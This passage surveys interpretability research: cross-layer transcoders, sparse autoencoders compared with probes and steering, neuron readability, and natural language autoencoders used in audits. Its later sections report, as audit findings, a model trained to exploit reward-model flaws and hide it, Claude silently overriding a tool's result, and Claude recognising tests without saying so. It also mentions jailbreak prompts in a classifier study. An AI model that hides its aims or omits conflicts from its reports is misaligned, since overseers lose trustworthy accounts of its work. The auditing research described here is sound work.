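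Whether a smaller graph is more faithful depends on what it has merged. Models often amplify the same feature over several layers, and a single cross-layer latent can reasonably stand for all the repeated copies. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to latents at layer 1. But the per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the CLT graph lacked. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really relies on this reinforcement, the CLT is unfaithful.

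Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this with a two-layer network whose mechanism they had set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons:

```
e = ReLU(a − b − 1)      f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)      h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
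```

The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. It learned a lookup table at the first layer, including one latent for each of the four input combinations with a positive answer, and those latents wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders could not do this, and their second-layer latents used the first layer's results.

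The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. Anthropic's penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions a latent writes. If a latent with the value 1 writes a direction of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N.

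Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in language models. Their CLT for GPT-2 often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers supplied nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output. In a preliminary test on two other CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

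The choice of transcoder can change a researcher's conclusion. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly predicts "sell" in its list of verbs. The per-layer transcoder graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that general grammar contributes to the prediction. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and reversing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph has no equivalent latents and runs almost directly from the earliest latents to the output, which looks like pure memorisation.

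The experiment with "selling" changed the original model's behaviour, which supports the per-layer account. This evidence is not conclusive, because a direction can influence a word without being a separate step in the model's usual computation. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right in this case. Their toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is far easier to learn there than in a language model.

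They propose penalising a latent separately for each layer it writes to, but had not trained a CLT this way. A reader who had tried this on Qwen3 replied that it made little difference to how activity was spread across layers. Another proposal is to let latents write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, saving storage and computing. It would also rule out the longest shortcuts, though shortcuts within five layers would remain possible. To detect one, a researcher can block what the earlier layer passes to the later one in the original model. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably just reinforcing the same feature. If it fails, the circuit needs the intermediate step.

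## Comparison with simpler and newer methods

One wide SAE for a large model holds billions of weights, and describing its latents can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To be worth using, it should do something that cheaper methods cannot. Researchers have mostly compared the methods on two jobs: detecting a concept in a model's activations, and steering, which means changing the activations so that the model writes about a chosen concept.

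### Detecting a known concept

The usual low-compute method is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the concept the probe was trained to detect is present. A probe for Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 weights, while an SAE with 262,144 latents has about half a million times as many. But training a probe requires labelled examples.

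In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

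The team scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap.

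The SAE had also lost relevant information. Linear probes trained on its reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than probes trained on the activations. After these results and negative results from other groups, the team made research on improving SAEs a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as one of its tools.

Harmful intent might be a concept that SAEs handle badly, so a test on many concepts is more informative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covers 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to naming an athlete's sport. The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several classifiers, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. They started with five standard kinds of classifier trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations, then added classifiers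 built on 16 or 128 SAE latents to the options and checked whether the score on the new data rose.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. With few examples, or with one class much rarer than the other, the practitioner chose SAEs for up to 40 datasets, but the average score did not improve. SAEs also did not help when some training labels were wrong, and they generally did worse than a probe when the test prompts were of a different kind from the training prompts. In one such case, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it does not fire on the French phrase.

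Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, rather than only its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAEs beat the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they could use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Newer SAE designs are unlikely to change these results much. Across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

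### Why the probe has the advantage

A linear probe reads the whole activation, including the part that the SAE misses. With w for the probe's weights and e for the reconstruction error, its total is

```
w · x = w · x̂ + w · e
```

A classifier built on latents has no access to the last term.

Probes also benefit from being trained on labeled examples of the target concept. An SAE may not learn a feature for harmful requests, because such requests are rare in ordinary training text and leaving out a rare feature barely changes the SAE's training loss.

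The model may also have no single feature for harmful intent, which Smith and colleagues suggest could be a loose mixture of many concepts. A probe can add these up along one direction, while a handful of latents would cover only some of them. The SAE would then be a poor tool for detecting harmful intent even if it represented the model's features correctly, so the result would not be evidence against its representational faithfulness.

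### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each should have had a matching latent. For the methods that need labelled data, a language model wrote 144 examples for each concept, at a cost of less than one cent per concept.

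Steering meant adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
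|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It needs no training, yet it beat the sparse autoencoder at both detection and steering.

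Poor descriptions explain much of the SAE's low detection score. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma, scored 0.914, so the detection test was not demanding. Choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered even worse than the SAE, so a direction that recognises a concept may not be much use for producing it.

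Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering results to the choice of latents. They list the 20 words that a latent's direction promotes, amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether one of those words becomes a likely continuation. Latents that pass tend to be in later layers, and few of them respond to the same words they promote. A latent that fires on "primary" failed the test, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent that promotes "hair" passed, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

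Keeping only latents with a high score on this test raised the AxBench result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' figures of 0.191 and 0.140. But Arad and colleagues' latents scored much higher than those figures even without the filter, so part of the gain comes from other differences in the set-up. The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts.

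Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched latents to tags, kept the 50 best pairs per forum and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums the SAEs came close to the published LoRA score, though prompting still scored higher. This test again covers only concepts for which the dictionary has a good latent. Using several latents may also help, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe steer about equally well. The paper also reports that ranking latents only by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour is not the best way to choose them.

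SAEs can therefore steer better than AxBench first suggested, but anyone who can name the concept can usually ask for it in a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products. They see its value in research, where it can confirm that a latent has the effect its description implies. Clear wins over baselines are rare, and Smith and colleagues note that most involve simple concepts in somewhat contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

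### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

All these tests start with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is why the results were so negative, since SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts. A probe needs labels, whereas a researcher can look through a list of active latents without deciding in advance what to look for.

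In the harmful-intent project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. That also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

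Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent exposed errors in CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled "grammatical". The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

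However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find both problems with an ordinary probe, by reading the texts where it scored highest or disagreed with the labels. The SAE was more convenient because public websites already describe its latents, and it can separate several properties of a dataset, while a probe gives one overall score. Using an SAE this way can also take little computing. Smith and colleagues point out that a team can debug a dataset with a public SAE for a different model, because the aim is to learn about the data.

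Auditing a model is harder, because the auditor does not know what to look for and the model may conceal it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which automated auditors could uncover this with the help of an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. The first SAE may have helped partly by letting the auditors search for incriminating training documents. This dependence on the training documents also limits what an SAE can discover in a model whose training data is secret.

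Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results, and the six people who wrote the technical paper had all co-written the earlier report. They acknowledge that a good suite of SAEs costs more than probes or steering vectors. They justify it as a way to trace multi-step behaviour across layers, for example in jailbreaks or when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached an answer. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) also suggests using the suite to audit AI agents and debug unexpected behaviour. These uses are hopes for future research, and they face the problems with cross-layer circuits described above.

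### Reading the neurons directly

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for this and that superposition was the wrong explanation. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit, now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network was not storing cars there.

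Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with standard improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In versions with fewer neurons, each neuron represented a broader category, such as cars in general rather than a particular kind of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons would instead have represented unrelated features with the same neurons.

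Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one end of a neuron's range, since these neurons can take large positive or negative values.) Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have started with one use and gained related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Any neuron would seem to have one job if "related" were defined loosely enough, so tests of prediction are stronger evidence.

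In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the model's loss is about 2 nats, that is an increase of roughly 0.06 nats. Delisle and Tan measured increases of 0.08 to 0.24 nats when they inserted SAEs into single layers of other models. But the remaining neuron activations are less sparse than SAE codes. If an MLP uses 5,000 neurons on a token, the remaining 7.8% are 390 neurons, while most published SAEs activate on average fewer than 200 features per token.

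AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, for neurons as for SAE latents, because the comparison is with random text. A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also helped the judge write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

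Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. Because they are the model's own parts, a circuit of neurons cannot contain an invented unit like the memorised latent in Olah's toy model. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that the latents most similar to neurons accounted for nearly all of a transcoder's agreement with the MLP.

Neurons exist only inside MLPs, however, so describing the residual stream still requires another set of directions. Superposition also remains when neurons are used. An MLP usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, even if every neuron has only one function.

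The choice of text may also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability should above all help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and therefore asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, random words, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post offers no evidence that neurons would fail these tests, but a neuron with one clear role on ordinary text could have a different role on text the agents never examined.

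### Describing activations in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

```
explanation:      z = AV(x)
reconstruction:   x̂ = AR(z)
loss:             L = ‖x − x̂‖²
```

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a "round trip" from an activation x to text and back. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a prompt in which x replaces one token's starting vector, and it writes a few short paragraphs about x. The activation reconstructor (AR), which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the paragraphs and produces a vector that should match x.

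Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to at the end of a text. The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning to explain activations, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to better reconstructions. This second stage raises explained variance from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer learns from the summaries what a plausible explanation looks like, so plausibility alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

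Anthropic used NLAs to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

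In another case, a coding tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and was using that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis by showing that SAE latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran.

The team also looked for signs that Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which was two sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. The figures are useful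 for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared an NLA directly with an SAE on the model with the hidden aim, training both on general text only. Auditing agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data, but the SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that connected those habits to flaws in reward models. The NLA had an advantage because its two parts began as copies of the audited model, which had already learned from the relevant documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage. The result also depended on the layer, as the output of NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models.

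The explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain many false details, and training did not make these less frequent. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more often right than specific claims, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about what the model is representing are much harder to verify. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that an explanation about dogs is probably, but not certainly, wrong when the text is a baking recipe.

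The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE's encoder is much less able to do this. Interventions give some evidence that the explanations reflect the activation. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of how Claude was planning a rhyme, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the activation. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time. When they instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

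The other weakness is the amount of computing required. The reinforcement learning for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took 36 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining one activation takes about 500 times the computing that the model uses to process one token. A wide SAE's encoder uses about a twentieth of the computing that the model uses per token, or roughly 1/10,000 of what an explanation takes. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating 5 million tokens, and the team considers longer transcripts impractical.

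### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for one layer of Gemma 3 27B, with 16-bit weights. The SAE has 262,144 latents, and the NLA reads a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

| Method | Must be trained | Must be stored | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One direction per concept, from labelled examples | 11 KB per concept | Accurate on new examples, but the model may not use the direction |
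| SAE | A dictionary, from billions of activations | 5.6 GB, plus descriptions | Small delta loss at many sites; many latents differ between runs, and some miss cases |
| Neurons | Nothing | Descriptions only | Part of the model's own computation; descriptions tested mainly on strong activations |
| NLA | Two language models | About 90 GB | Hypotheses confirmed in audits, but many false details |

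Because these methods need different amounts of resources, they suit different amounts of text. A probe or an SAE can scan a large collection for passages worth studying, and an NLA can then explain a few hundred activations from those passages. An SAE is worth the extra resources it needs over a probe only if researchers don't know in advance what to look for.
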